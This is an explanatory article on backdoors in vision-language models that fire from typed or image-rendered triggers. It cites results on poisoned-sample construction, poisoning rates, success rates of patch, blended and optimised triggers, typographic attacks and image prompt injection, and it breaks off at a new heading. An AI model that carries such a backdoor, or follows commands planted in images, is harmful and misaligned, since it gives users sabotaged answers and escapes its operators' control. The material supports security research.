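# Backdoor triggers written as text in images, and backdoors that fire from either text or image input

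## What is a backdoor that fires from either text or an image?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains or edits into an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. For example, a model that answers questions about photographs might describe street scenes and count cars correctly unless the input contains the word "BadMagic", in which case it gives a stock apology that it cannot follow the instruction. The model gives this apology whether a user types the word in an otherwise ordinary question or uploads a photo in which the word appears on a shop sign.

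The typed half of this case comes from an experiment, and the shop sign is an extrapolation. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, taught two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to give a fixed refusal whenever "BadMagic" appeared in the typed prompt. The refusal appeared on 100.0% of test inputs containing the word for LLaVA and 99.9% for Qwen, and on none of the inputs without it. The benchmark's image triggers were patches of noise, a faint Hello Kitty overlay, wave patterns and whole pictures. None was a rendered-text trigger, meaning a word or phrase drawn as legible pixels, and a result for a noise patch may not hold for a written word.

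### Poisoned samples and success rates

*Phantasia* (2026) gives the definition in two lines. For a model f, an input x with the correct output y, a trigger τ and an operation G that inserts the trigger, a backdoor satisfies

f(x) = y and f(G(x, τ)) = t,

where t is the output the attacker wants. G may paste a small patch on a picture or slip an odd token into a sentence. For a model that writes whole sentences the second condition can be looser, and it is enough that the output contains the attacker's string somewhere.

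Attackers usually establish the second condition through training data. A poisoned sample is a training example that pairs the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) creates poisoned samples from ordinary image and caption pairs by adding a 20 by 20 pixel pattern to the image and inserting a target text such as "banana" at a random point in the caption, while leaving the prompt unchanged. Training then minimises the sum of the errors on clean and poisoned samples. An attacker who controls the training code can give the poisoned samples more weight, but one who can only add samples to the data has to accept equal weighting.

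The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples relative to the training set, but studies count it differently. *BackdoorVLM* uses 200 poisoned samples alongside 20,000 clean ones, a rate of about 1%. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which studies an image-editing model, states the rate per group. Its "5%" for a backdoor that fires from either text or an image means three groups of 5% each (text trigger, image trigger, and both), so 15% of the training set carries a trigger. The two papers' percentages can't be compared without conversion.

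Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Lyu and colleagues report it as a fraction, so if 999 of 1,000 outputs contain the target text, the ASR is 0.999. The test for whether the behaviour appears depends on the behaviour. *BackdoorVLM* requires an exact match for the refusal, but for a jailbreak (compliance with a harmful request) it checks whether the reply follows a compliant template.

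An ASR also needs a baseline. On the jailbreak test, the original, unpoisoned LLaVA complied 35.6% of the time. A version poisoned with a small noise patch complied on 32.3% of inputs with the patch and 26.1% of inputs without it. Most of the 32.3% is therefore compliance that occurs without the trigger. The patch added only about six percentage points, and even with it the poisoned model complied less often than the original.

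### One image and one question through the model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Its three main parts are a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces a photo of cats and the question "What are those?" through these parts.

The vision encoder cuts the photo into fixed-size squares and turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that describe what is in the picture. The projector converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words, with the same length. The question takes a shorter route: it splits into tokens ("What", "are", "those"), and each token has its own vector already. The model joins both runs of vectors end to end, and the language model writes its answer from the joined sequence one token at a time. In symbols, with image I, question x and answer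 y,

p(y | x, I) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, I),

so every word of the answer depends on the image, the question and the words before it. The answer here is "two cats".

The language model receives the picture and the question as one sequence of vectors in a shared embedding space. A backdoor in the language model responds to vectors, so either the prompt or the picture could in principle trigger it. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a text backdoor fires whenever the trigger's vector appears anywhere in the sequence, whether it came from the prompt or the picture. They limit the claim to models that process the joined sequence in this way, since other designs keep image information in a separate stream that the language model accesses through dedicated layers.

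Their hypothesis does not settle the shop sign case, because they made their test images by numerically optimising them towards the trigger's vector. In a photo of a sign, the model produces vectors for squares that show bits of lettering, which may not resemble the vector of the typed word. Whether they do depends on how the model gets from letter shapes to words.

An attacker does not have to train all three parts. The main *BackdoorVLM* experiments trained the language model and the projector but kept the vision encoder frozen. Lyu and colleagues trained only the adaptor between the encoder and the language model, which serves as the projector in the model they attacked.

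### Four inputs, four rules

A trigger can be in the prompt, the image, both or neither, and a backdoor may follow any of four simple rules for when to fire. Under a text-only or image-only rule, it fires when the trigger is in that one place, regardless of what is in the other. An AND backdoor fires only when both the prompt and the image contain their part of the trigger. An OR backdoor, the kind in the opening case, fires when a trigger is in either or both.

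| Trigger present in | Text-only rule | Image-only rule | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| Text only | fires | normal | normal | fires |
| Image only | normal | fires | normal | fires |
| Both | fires | fires | fires | fires |

The bottom row is the same in every column. An experimenter who puts both triggers into every test input and reports an ASR of 99% has therefore shown that there is a backdoor, but not which rule it follows. According to Wang and colleagues' image-editing study, evaluations typically report only this joint figure.

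*BackdoorVLM* includes two LLaVA models that respond almost identically to a full two-part trigger but learned different rules. Both were trained to give the fixed refusal in response to VL-Trojan, which combines a short string of letters in the prompt with an optimised patch on the image (again no rendered word). With both parts present, the first model refused on 100.0% of inputs and the second on 98.8%. With the text alone, the rates were 100.0% and 9.3%. With the patch alone, neither model refused. The first had therefore learned a text-only rule, and the second something close to AND. Only the second was trained with single-trigger negatives, which are examples that pair one half of the trigger with a normal answer.

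The four cells also combine into one number. Wang and colleagues define an interaction score, which for two triggers is

v(both) − v(text only) − v(image only) + v(neither).

They compute v from how closely the output picture resembles the attacker's target. If v is instead set to 1 when the backdoor fires and 0 when the output is normal, the table gives a score of 0 for a text-only or image-only rule, +1 for AND and −1 for OR. A working OR trigger should therefore score clearly negative, because the second trigger adds nothing once the first has fired. However, text-only rules, image-only rules and models with no backdoor all score 0, so the score can supplement the four cells but not replace them.

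In real experiments the cells are percentages, and some results fit none of the columns. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) proposed AND triggers for models that answer questions about pictures. For comparison, it also built a backdoor triggered by a single word in the question, "consider", which reached 100% ASR. *BackdoorVLM* adapted the two-part design to make the model say "banana" when the picture showed a car. LLaVA did so on 22.6% of inputs with the text trigger, 9.7% with the image patch, 36.4% with both and 1.0% with neither. Each trigger has some effect alone and the two have more together, so neither AND nor OR describes this result well. Those names are reliable only when the cells are near 0% or 100%.

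### Backdoor, typographic attack or prompt injection?

The image-only cell has a complication of its own. Ordinary models, which nobody has tampered with, also react to words in pictures, sometimes drastically.

In a typographic attack, words in an image mislead the model about what the image shows. *SCAM* (2025) is a collection of real photographs for testing this. They show objects beside a post-it note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside a note that reads "taxi". *QuISE* (2026) traces the effect to 2021 work by Goh and colleagues on CLIP, in which a misleading label could override the object in the picture. CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image, and its image half serves as the vision encoder in some vision-language models (VLMs). *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that accuracy in the SCAM tests fell by an average of 26% across 99 VLMs.

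In prompt injection through an image, the model follows a command written in the image. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, treat this as a breach of authority, because the operator's policy and the user's question define the task, while an outside document or image may supply evidence but not commands. They planted commands in 191 documents and showed each document to six ordinary models, once as text and once as page images. One command was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. Qwen3-VL-8B did this on 77.96% of the page images, and the other five models did it on at most 1.12%. Qwen3-VL-8B's behavior is hard to tell from a backdoor from its inputs and outputs alone, because in both cases certain words in an image produce a fixed string.

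A model can read a command without following it. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), every model tested could recognise words placed on a picture of a tiger, but only the larger ones followed them as instructions. Liu and colleagues found that models often transcribe commands from the page without executing them. When a trigger rendered as an image does not fire, the model may therefore have failed to read it, or may have read it without acting on it.

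Prompt injection can mimic the selectivity of a backdoor trigger in models that nobody has poisoned. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a trial in which four commercial models were given the name Nova and asked how many stoplights an image showed. All four answered only "No" when the text in the image was addressed to Nova, but counted the stoplights when the name in the text was different.

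Papers use the term "typographic attack" loosely. *QuISE*, for example, includes instructions in images. Limiting the term to misleading labels is more useful here, because a misleading label and a command work differently. Neither requires access to the model's training.

Running the same input on an unaltered copy of the model helps distinguish a backdoor from a typographic attack or a prompt injection. If the copy behaves the same way, no backdoor is needed to explain the behaviour, and a false label in the text points to a typographic attack, while a command points to prompt injection. If only the suspect model reacts, the cause is something done to that model. For example, an ordinary model would have no reason to refuse because of a sign reading "BadMagic", which is neither the name of an object nor a command.

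*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) compares clean and backdoored text classifiers. On a sample whose correct label was "positive", the clean model gave that label high confidence and the backdoored model gave it low confidence.

A copy that went through the same fine-tuning without the poisoned samples is a better control than the original model, because fine-tuning also changes a model in harmless ways. In *BackdoorVLM*, the original LLaVA scored 106.1 on a standard measure of caption quality and the poisoned versions scored about 126. The difference probably reflects a change in answer style, since such scores shift with response format. Models also respond to injected commands only some of the time, so one run on each copy proves little. The copies have to differ in how often they respond over repeated runs.

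*BackdoorVLM* reports no figure for its original models on inputs that carry a trigger. This hardly matters when the trigger is "BadMagic" and the target output is an exact refusal string. It would matter a good deal if the trigger were meaningful words rendered in an image, such as a sign that reads "do not answer", because a model without a backdoor might also comply.

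## How does a vision-language model read words in an image?

A user can give a model the word "apple" by typing it or by uploading a picture that contains it. The model looks up the vectors for a typed word's tokens in a fixed table, so the word starts with the same vectors in every prompt.

A word drawn in an image reaches the model as pixels and has no entry in the table, so the vision encoder has to compute vectors for it. The vectors depend on the lettering, its size and position, and whatever surrounds it.

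### From letter shapes to image tokens

All the LLaVA models in the *SCAM* tests use the same vision encoder, ViT-L-14-336. It takes an image 336 pixels wide and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 squares. If "apple" is 60 pixels wide and 20 high, it touches five or six squares across and two or three down, depending on where it falls on the grid. Between 10 and 18 squares therefore contain some of the word, and many hold only part of a letter. If the word moves seven pixels to the right, the same squares contain different strokes.

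The encoder first turns each square into a vector that describes that square alone. It then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, where attention heads combine information from different squares. For a given token, a head assigns a weight aₜ to every token t in the image, with the weights summing to 1, and adds up what those tokens contain (vₜ) in those proportions:

head output = Σₜ aₜ vₜ

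An attention head that gives large weights to the image patches containing lettering can combine information about the strokes into one vector, which later layers can use to identify the word.

CLIP's encoder also has a class token, which belongs to no square and summarizes the whole picture. CLIP uses only this summary when it scores an image against a caption. LLaVA and similar VLMs also use the vectors of the individual squares, which the projector turns into image tokens.

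The image tokens for a drawn "apple" need not resemble the vector for the typed word. Image tokens and text tokens don't match one to one. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) note in *Same Content, Different Answers* that the developers of DeepSeek-OCR packed ten text tokens' worth of writing into a single image token and still recovered the text with 97% accuracy. Training usually doesn't require the vectors to match either, because it rewards correct answers, and the language model can learn to get these from image tokens that lie in their own region of the shared embedding space. Van Sprang and colleagues also found that models' internal vectors were more similar for the same content in two formats than for different content. This difference was larger in models that answered typed and drawn questions consistently.

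### CLIP and the note on the apple

CLIP's developers noticed its ability to read after it had begun to emerge. The credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) name Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, as the first to observe that it was learning to read. According to *Not What You Asked For*, CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web and learned to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, which is presumably why recognising letters helped.

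Goh and colleagues showed that writing in an image can make CLIP misclassify it. In one of their examples, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP recognised an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. For a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a probability of 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". To classify a picture, CLIP compares its summary vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". The fruit and the writing both contribute to the picture's vector, so the writing can bring it closer to the "iPod" caption than to the "apple" caption.

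SCAM measured the effect on 1,162 photographs with 660 kinds of object and 206 different words. Each photo has three versions: one with the handwritten note, one with the writing painted over, and one with the word put back in a computer font. The average drop of 26 percentage points is for the handwritten notes, across 99 models. The paper calls these models VLMs, but they are CLIP-type models that match images to captions. With the computer font the drop was 36 points, perhaps because clean type is easier to read.

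Susceptibility varied with the size of the encoder's grid squares and, more strongly, with its training data. Among models trained on the same data, one with 32-pixel squares kept 74.68% accuracy on the handwritten notes, while several with 14-pixel squares kept about 62%. Encoders with smaller squares may resolve letters better, although one large model with 14-pixel squares reached 70.89%. A single encoder design scored from 68.39% to 91.82% depending on the image collection it was trained on.

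In a separate test, *SCAM* asked models that write answers to choose between the object and the word on the note. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.6 fell from about 98% accuracy with the writing painted over to about 58% with it visible. The 34B version, which has the same vision encoder but a larger language model, fell only to 84.85%. The image tokens evidently carried enough information about the object for a stronger language model to answer correctly. GPT-4o lost only 2.67 points, but it may have read the notes and ignored them, so resistance to typographic attacks is weak evidence about whether a model could read a rendered-text trigger.

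A robot that misreads a label can make a physical mistake. *Not What You Asked For* placed stickers with the names of target objects in simulated homes, and the attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes. The robot sometimes picked up and delivered the wrong object, because the false label stayed in its map of the room after the sticker left its view. The experimenters had to add CLIP to the robot's perception system for this test, since its original object detector does not respond to written labels.

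### Attention heads that carry written words

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) examined where in CLIP's image encoder written words can be identified. They pasted a wrong label onto each picture in ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. After every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the pasted word. Object accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. Word accuracy stayed low at first, rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model. The final class token therefore records which of the 100 words is present, not just that the picture contains text.

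The rises came from the attention steps, so they examined individual heads. They added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally had little or none, and measured how much of the class token's attention to the picture fell on that text. For one head and one image, this is

Σ aₜ over squares with text ÷ Σ aₜ over all squares.

Summing this over the images gives the head's typographic attention score. In ViT-B, the smallest model, only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network. The word classifier's accuracy jumped only after their layers. The highest-scoring head also attended more to the picture in some of the unedited ImageNet photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks and copyright tags.

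A head can attend to text without affecting the result, so Hufe and colleagues tested heads by switching them off, setting their contribution to the class token to zero. They worked down the ranking and kept a head off if this improved accuracy on the pictures with pasted words. They stopped before the accuracy loss on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures reached one percentage point, or earlier if several heads in a row brought no improvement. They switched off 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L. Across the five models, they switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads.

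ViT-G improved the most on the typographic ImageNet-100, where its accuracy rose 22.06 points, from 46.70% to 68.76%. Its accuracy on the ordinary version fell by 0.66 points, and no model lost a full point on that version. The largest loss on other ordinary datasets was 1.74 points. Word recognition fell far more. On a test with a short list of candidate words, ViT-B dropped from 55.53% to 25.03%, so the heads that let written text mislead CLIP are largely the same ones it uses to read.

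These heads don't account for all of the lost accuracy, however. For comparison, Hufe and colleagues used text-detection software to find the pasted words and blurred them before the pictures reached the encoder. In ViT-B, blurring improved accuracy by 21.58 points and switching off the heads improved it by 19.90, so the heads account for nearly all of the loss. In ViT-G, the gains were 32.86 and 22.06 points, so switching off the heads recovered only about two-thirds as much accuracy as blurring.

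Dyslexify's search needs labelled pictures because it measures accuracy after each head. It also ranks heads by where their attention goes, which does not reveal what they pass on. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead examine each head's output. Using unlabelled photographs, they train a dictionary that breaks this output into many features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. They then collect the pictures that activate each feature most strongly and look for what those pictures have in common. For example, if the pictures show a menu, a watermark and a product label, the feature probably represents writing, since that is all they share.

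The Clarity Score is the average similarity among the pictures that activate a feature most strongly. Attention heads whose features score low are candidates for carrying words. A second score measures how much of a feature's activation comes from image squares that contain text. This second score requires pictures with an added strip of text, but no labels for the objects in them. In the selected heads, the method then redirects the class token's attention away from the picture.

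On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading labels, the average accuracy of five CLIP models rose from 55.1% to 69.9% with the Clarity Score and 70.8% with the second score. Dyslexify reached 66.1% in the same comparison. The largest gain was 46.9 points, on a small set of objects with sticky notes. The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 1% on ordinary pictures, but the largest model lost 3.3 points with the Clarity Score version. A variant that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

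The selected heads respond in large part to the look of writing. When Liu, Ye and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled characters, the second score ranked the heads in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14). Some features respond to particular words. In a test with 100 different words, 69% of the text features in one late layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least half of the ten images that activated them most strongly. A rendered-text trigger relies on this word-specific information, since a backdoor tied to "BadMagic" should not fire on every image that contains text.

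Both sets of CLIP results concern the class token. Hufe and colleagues warn that written words could still reach a LLaVA-type model through the vectors of individual squares. Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment inside the vision encoders of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, setting the selected heads' entire output to zero. Accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose modestly in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and barely changed in InternVL3.5. The gain in Gemma 3 was about one point, and zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads did about as well on the easy and medium questions. So although there is strong evidence that a few heads carry written words into CLIP's class token, there is only weak evidence that a few heads carry them into the squares' vectors, which are what matter in a VLM.

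### The same question, typed and drawn

A model can transcribe a drawn question perfectly and still answer it differently from the typed version. Van Sprang and colleagues tested this with 15 models on general knowledge, science, arithmetic and a new set of equations. Each question came in three forms: typed, drawn as black text on white, and mixed, with one part typed and another drawn. The models also had to transcribe the drawn text, and the main analysis includes only questions where they got every letter and digit right. Consistency is the share of the N questions for which a model gives the same answer in all three forms:

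consistency = |{x : f(typed x) = f(drawn x) = f(mixed x)}| / N

It ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier and many are small, so newer models may do better.

Most models were more accurate with typed questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% on typed general-knowledge questions and 77.0% on drawn ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the two models that *BackdoorVLM* poisoned, typed and drawn accuracies differed by less than three points on all four tests. But of the questions it could answer in at least one form, it failed 31.7% in at least one other. The averages stayed close because the errors fell on different questions. A backdoor test should compare the typed and drawn versions of the same input, because two similar success rates do not show that the same inputs triggered the behaviour.

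Models are less accurate on questions shown as images partly because they work through them differently. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that they write much shorter answers and skip the step-by-step calculation they would do for typed text. Light fine-tuning, with no change to the architecture, raised accuracy on text in images to at least the level for typed text. Telling a model to transcribe the question first is less dependable. Van Sprang and colleagues found that this helped GPT-5-mini on many tests but lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Small's general-knowledge accuracy by 13.1 points.

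*TokenSwap* (2026) measured a related gap by replacing words in a prompt with images of what they stand for. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one replacement and by around 20 with more. Adding blank white images to an unaltered prompt changed accuracy by at most one point, so the longer input does not explain the loss. The main test used pictures of things, so its figures do not measure how much accuracy falls when the words themselves are drawn as images.

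*VISTA-Bench* (2026) found almost no gap between typed and drawn text when the drawn text was large or in a standard font. This seems to conflict with van Sprang and colleagues, who found that resolution and colour affected accuracy but font did not. The results may differ because van Sprang and colleagues looked only at text the models had transcribed correctly, which leaves out cases where an awkward font made the words unreadable. Font may mainly affect whether a model can read the text at all.

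### Size, rotation, blur and contrast

*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) provides the most detailed measurements of legibility. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B on 1,000 harmful requests, both as typed text and as images, and counted how often the models gave useful help. The images showed black text on a white background of 1024 by 1024 pixels, according to a Cisco blog post about the study by Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues.

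At a font size of 6 pixels, the models helped with between 0.3% and 24% of the requests. The rate rose quickly up to 10 pixels and then levelled off, which suggests that the models began to read reliably at around 8 to 10 pixels. This threshold is specific to these images and models. If an encoder shrank the same image to 336 pixels, a 20-pixel font would be less than 7 pixels high, or about half of one 14-pixel square. Legibility depends on the size of the letters after the model has resized the image, so a person may easily read text in the original that the model cannot.

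The other changes used a 20-pixel font, and their effects depended on the model:

| Change to the image | Effect on the rate of harmful help |
|---|---|
| 30° rotation | Roughly halved for Claude, Mistral and Qwen; GPT-4o went from 7.7% to 6.1% |
| Moderate blur | Almost no change for Mistral; down 10 points for Qwen |
| Heavy blur | Down sharply for all four; 0.7% for Claude |
| Blur, noise and low contrast together | Down sharply for all four |

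The last row does not isolate contrast, since blur alone could have produced much of the drop.

These rates depend on both whether a model can read the text and whether it is willing to comply. GPT-4o helped with 35.6% of the typed requests but only 7.7% of those drawn at 20 pixels, a size that should have been easy to read. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute this drop to stronger safety filtering. Because GPT-4o's rate was already so low, its stability under rotation is weak evidence that the model reads tilted text well. The Mistral and Qwen results are better evidence about legibility, since those models complied with readable images about as often as with typed text.

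*Reading Between the Pixels* also used two separate models to measure the distance between each image's vector and the vector of the same text in typed form. All four tested models gave less harmful help under conditions that increased this distance, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across font sizes. Researchers can therefore use the distance to estimate legibility without running the target model, but the target may represent the same image differently than the measuring models do.

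### Legibility and backdoor triggers

A backdoor trained with a typed word can fire from an image only if the model can read the word there. If blur or resizing has removed the letter shapes, the image tokens contain nothing that identifies the word. Unusual trigger words may need clearer images than ordinary ones. *VISTA-Bench* suggests that when text is the only content of an image, models are more likely to replace characters they misread with ones that are likely in the language. A model could turn "BadMagic" into "Bad Magic", and it would have even less to guess from with a random string of letters. A backdoor trained on images of the trigger text may not require the model to read it, because the model could learn the shape of the lettering as it would learn a patch trigger.

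Correctly reading a word in an image doesn't show that a backdoor trained on the typed word will fire. When a model transcribes "BadMagic" from a sign, it shows only that it can produce the right output from the image tokens. The backdoor may depend on the typed token's vector, which the image might never produce, or on a later representation that typed and drawn words share, and only transfer experiments can distinguish these possibilities. Such experiments can use van Sprang and colleagues' control by asking the model to transcribe every test image and reporting the image-only ASR separately for the images it transcribed correctly. If the backdoor doesn't fire on those images, the failure isn't due to illegible lettering.

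## Which visual triggers have been tested, and how reliably do they work?

Most image triggers in published experiments are not words. A limited search found no study that trains a vision-language model with a rendered word or phrase as its only trigger, so the measured success rates are all for other kinds of visual trigger.

Visual triggers differ in what the model has to detect. A small patch adds an unusual texture in one place. A faint picture blended over the photo, a wave pattern or a change to the photo's frequency spectrum leaves traces almost everywhere in the image. When a whole picture is the trigger, the model only has to recognise that picture. Graffiti varies in style and position, so the model has to recognise it as a category. One recent design requires the model to identify what a small inset picture shows. A rendered word would require the model to distinguish one string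 of letters from another.

### Patches, waves and blended pictures

*BackdoorVLM* has the widest comparison because it tests many triggers on the same two models, LLaVA and Qwen. Its clean training samples are a mix of photo captions, short questions and answers about photos, and longer dialogues. The main runs add 200 poisoned samples, or about 1%, and LLaVA is trained on the whole set twice.

The benchmark includes two behaviours besides the fixed refusal, the jailbreak and the substitution of a banana for a car. In malicious injection, the model answers normally and then adds the sentence "Bad model with backdoor injection." In perceptual hijack, it answers as though the picture were the Mona Lisa.

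The noise patch is a square of random noise, 30 pixels wide, placed at a different position in each image. On an image 336 pixels wide, it covers 0.8% of the area and overlaps 9 to 16 of the 576 squares into which LLaVA divides the image. On a photo 640 pixels wide that the model then shrinks to 336, the patch ends up about 16 pixels wide.

The blended trigger mixes a picture of Hello Kitty into the whole photo:

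new pixel = 0.8 × photo pixel + 0.2 × Hello Kitty pixel

The wave trigger adds a sinusoidal pattern that shows up as faint stripes. The whole-image trigger, adapted from the ImgTrojan attack, replaces the photo with one particular picture.

The table gives the ASR in per cent at about 1% poisoning, first for LLaVA and then for Qwen. The last row shows the typed word "BadMagic" for comparison.

| Trigger | Refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | Car becomes banana | Mona Lisa |
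|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
| Wave pattern | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 34.6 | 25.1 / 23.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 |
| Blended picture | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| Whole image | 99.9 / 94.9 | not tested | 99.7 / 100.0 | not tested | 98.9 / 79.1 |
| Typed "BadMagic" | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |

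For refusals, only the whole-image trigger worked nearly as well as the typed word on both models. Its drawback for an attacker is that it replaces the photo the user wanted to ask about. The blended picture leaves the photo recognisable and worked well on LLaVA, but its ASR on Qwen was lower for every behaviour.

Some of the smaller figures do not show a working trigger. The poisoned LLaVA called cars bananas on 17.1% of test inputs with the patch and 11.2% without it, while the unpoisoned model never did. The poisoned model had partly learned the substitution without learning when to make it. The wave pattern gave a similar result, with rates of 25.1% when it was present and 10.1% when it was absent. The substitution is also harder to teach than a fixed refusal, since even the typed word produced it only 73.0% of the time on LLaVA.

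### What more training changes

The patch failed on LLaVA largely because there were too few poisoned examples. With 1,000 poisoned samples instead of 200, a rate of about 5%, its ASR for refusals rose from 0.0% to 99.0%, and the wave pattern's rose from 0.0% to 98.8%. Both also exceeded 98% for the added sentence. The patch remained weaker for the banana substitution (71.7%) and the Mona Lisa (65.4%). The wave pattern reached only 66.1% for jailbreaks, compared with 16.3% without the pattern.

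More passes through the same data also helped. In runs of up to five epochs at 1% poisoning, the patch's ASR rose within the first few epochs, but the patch stayed unreliable for behaviours that depend on what the picture shows. The 0.0% in the table therefore reflects what LLaVA learned from 200 examples in two epochs, not a limit on what it can perceive.

A separate comparison at 5% poisoning varied which parts of LLaVA the attacker trained. The patch produced refusals on 99.8% of inputs when only the vision encoder was trained, and on 99.3% when only the language model and projector were. A frozen encoder therefore passes on enough information about the noise patch for the rest of the model to act on. The choice mattered more for the Mona Lisa behaviour, where the ASR was 59.5% with the encoder frozen and 98.4% with every part trained.

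*BackdoorVLM* attributes the blended Hello Kitty picture's advantage to the large area it covers. Area can't be the whole explanation, because the striped wave pattern also covers the whole image and did little better than the patch at 1%. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the stripes' weak result to models being robust to frequency-domain triggers, yet LLaVA learned the stripes well from 1,000 examples. The picture may also work better because Hello Kitty is a recognisable figure, for which a pretrained encoder already computes distinctive features, whereas noise and stripes resemble nothing in particular. The benchmark has no trigger that is both small and recognisable, so it can't separate the effect of area from that of recognisability.

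Grad-CAM heatmaps, which estimate which regions of an image most influence the output, provide some further evidence about how the models use these marks. In a comparison of only two photos, the influence was concentrated on the noise patch but spread out across the blended picture, which suggests that a fragment of the blend may be enough to trigger the backdoor. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own backdoored model, which focused on both the parts of the photo relevant to the question and the trigger in the upper left corner. After they removed much of the visual information, the model still produced the attacker's text, followed by a basic description of the scene.

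### Small pictures that carry the target caption

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, tested small, recognisable pictures as triggers. Each poisoned sample is a photo with one of these pictures pasted into the top left corner, and a caption that describes the inset instead of the photo. Because the inset changes from one sample to the next, the model cannot rely on memorising a single pair and has to learn to describe any inset it is shown and ignore the rest of the image. An inset of a pig then makes the model describe a pig, whatever the photo shows.

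They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 for one epoch, with 3,500 captioned images as the clean data, and tested it on unseen photos and insets. They counted an output as a success if its sentence vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to that of the inset's caption. This standard is looser than *BackdoorVLM*'s exact match for refusals, and a description that gets the subject right but the details wrong could pass.

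On photos from the Flickr8k collection with insets 64 pixels wide, the attack succeeded on 92.00% of inputs for LLaVA, 80.33% for Qwen3-VL and 81.67% for MiniGPT-v2. The backdoored LLaVA did about as well when it received the small picture alone, with its description passing the same test 90.00% of the time.

An unpoisoned model also passed the test on 43.33% of images with an inset, because it recognised and mentioned the inset. The backdoor itself therefore contributes much less than 92.00%. Rendered words would cause the same problem if the attacker's target were related to their meaning, since ordinary models read and repeat text in images.

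MTAttack, an earlier design that binds several triggers to several fixed outputs, memorises pairs, whereas the plain insets used by Lin and colleagues teach the model a rule. MTAttack succeeded on 100.00% of inputs for the pairs in its training data and on none for a pair that Lin and colleagues held back. The corresponding rates for the plain insets were 97.29% and 92.00%.

### Optimised marks

A plain inset is easy to see. Lin and colleagues also made marks that have the same effect on the model without showing the little picture. They used a public vision encoder, Φ, and searched for a mark that minimised the distance

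‖Φ(photo with mark) − Φ(photo with inset)‖

averaged over many photos. One kind of mark is faint noise that changes no pixel by more than 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The other is a visible patch, which the search also pushes away from the appearance of the original inset.

On LLaVA and Flickr8k, the faint noise succeeded on 86.00% of inputs and the patch on 87.67%. Halving the permitted strength of the noise lowered its rate to 69.00%. An unpoisoned model described the hidden target for only 1.67% of images with the stronger noise and 2.00% with the patch. These results are better evidence of a backdoor than the plain inset's 92.00%, because almost none of the effect occurs without poisoning.

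The search needs a reference picture for each target, but an attacker can generate one from a caption. With reference pictures generated for 200 captions, the patch succeeded on 89.15% of inputs and the stronger noise on 83.68%. So the attacker can make a mark for a new target after the model has finished training.

The attack *VL-Trojan* (2024) combines a text trigger with an image patch optimised using CLIP's encoders. The text trigger is partly meant to compensate for the patch's limits when the attacker cannot inspect the target model. *BackdoorVLM* tested its own version of the patch only in models that also learned a text trigger, so its results do not show how well the patch works alone.

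Optimised attacks can still fail. Shadowcast, another attack in *BackdoorVLM*, alters training images slightly so that the encoder confuses two concepts. It adds no separate mark, so a picture of the source concept serves as the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* tested it with cars as the source concept and bananas as the target, and recorded an ASR of 0.0% on both models. Shadowcast was originally designed to swap similar concepts, which cars and bananas are not.

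### Moving, shrinking and mirroring a mark

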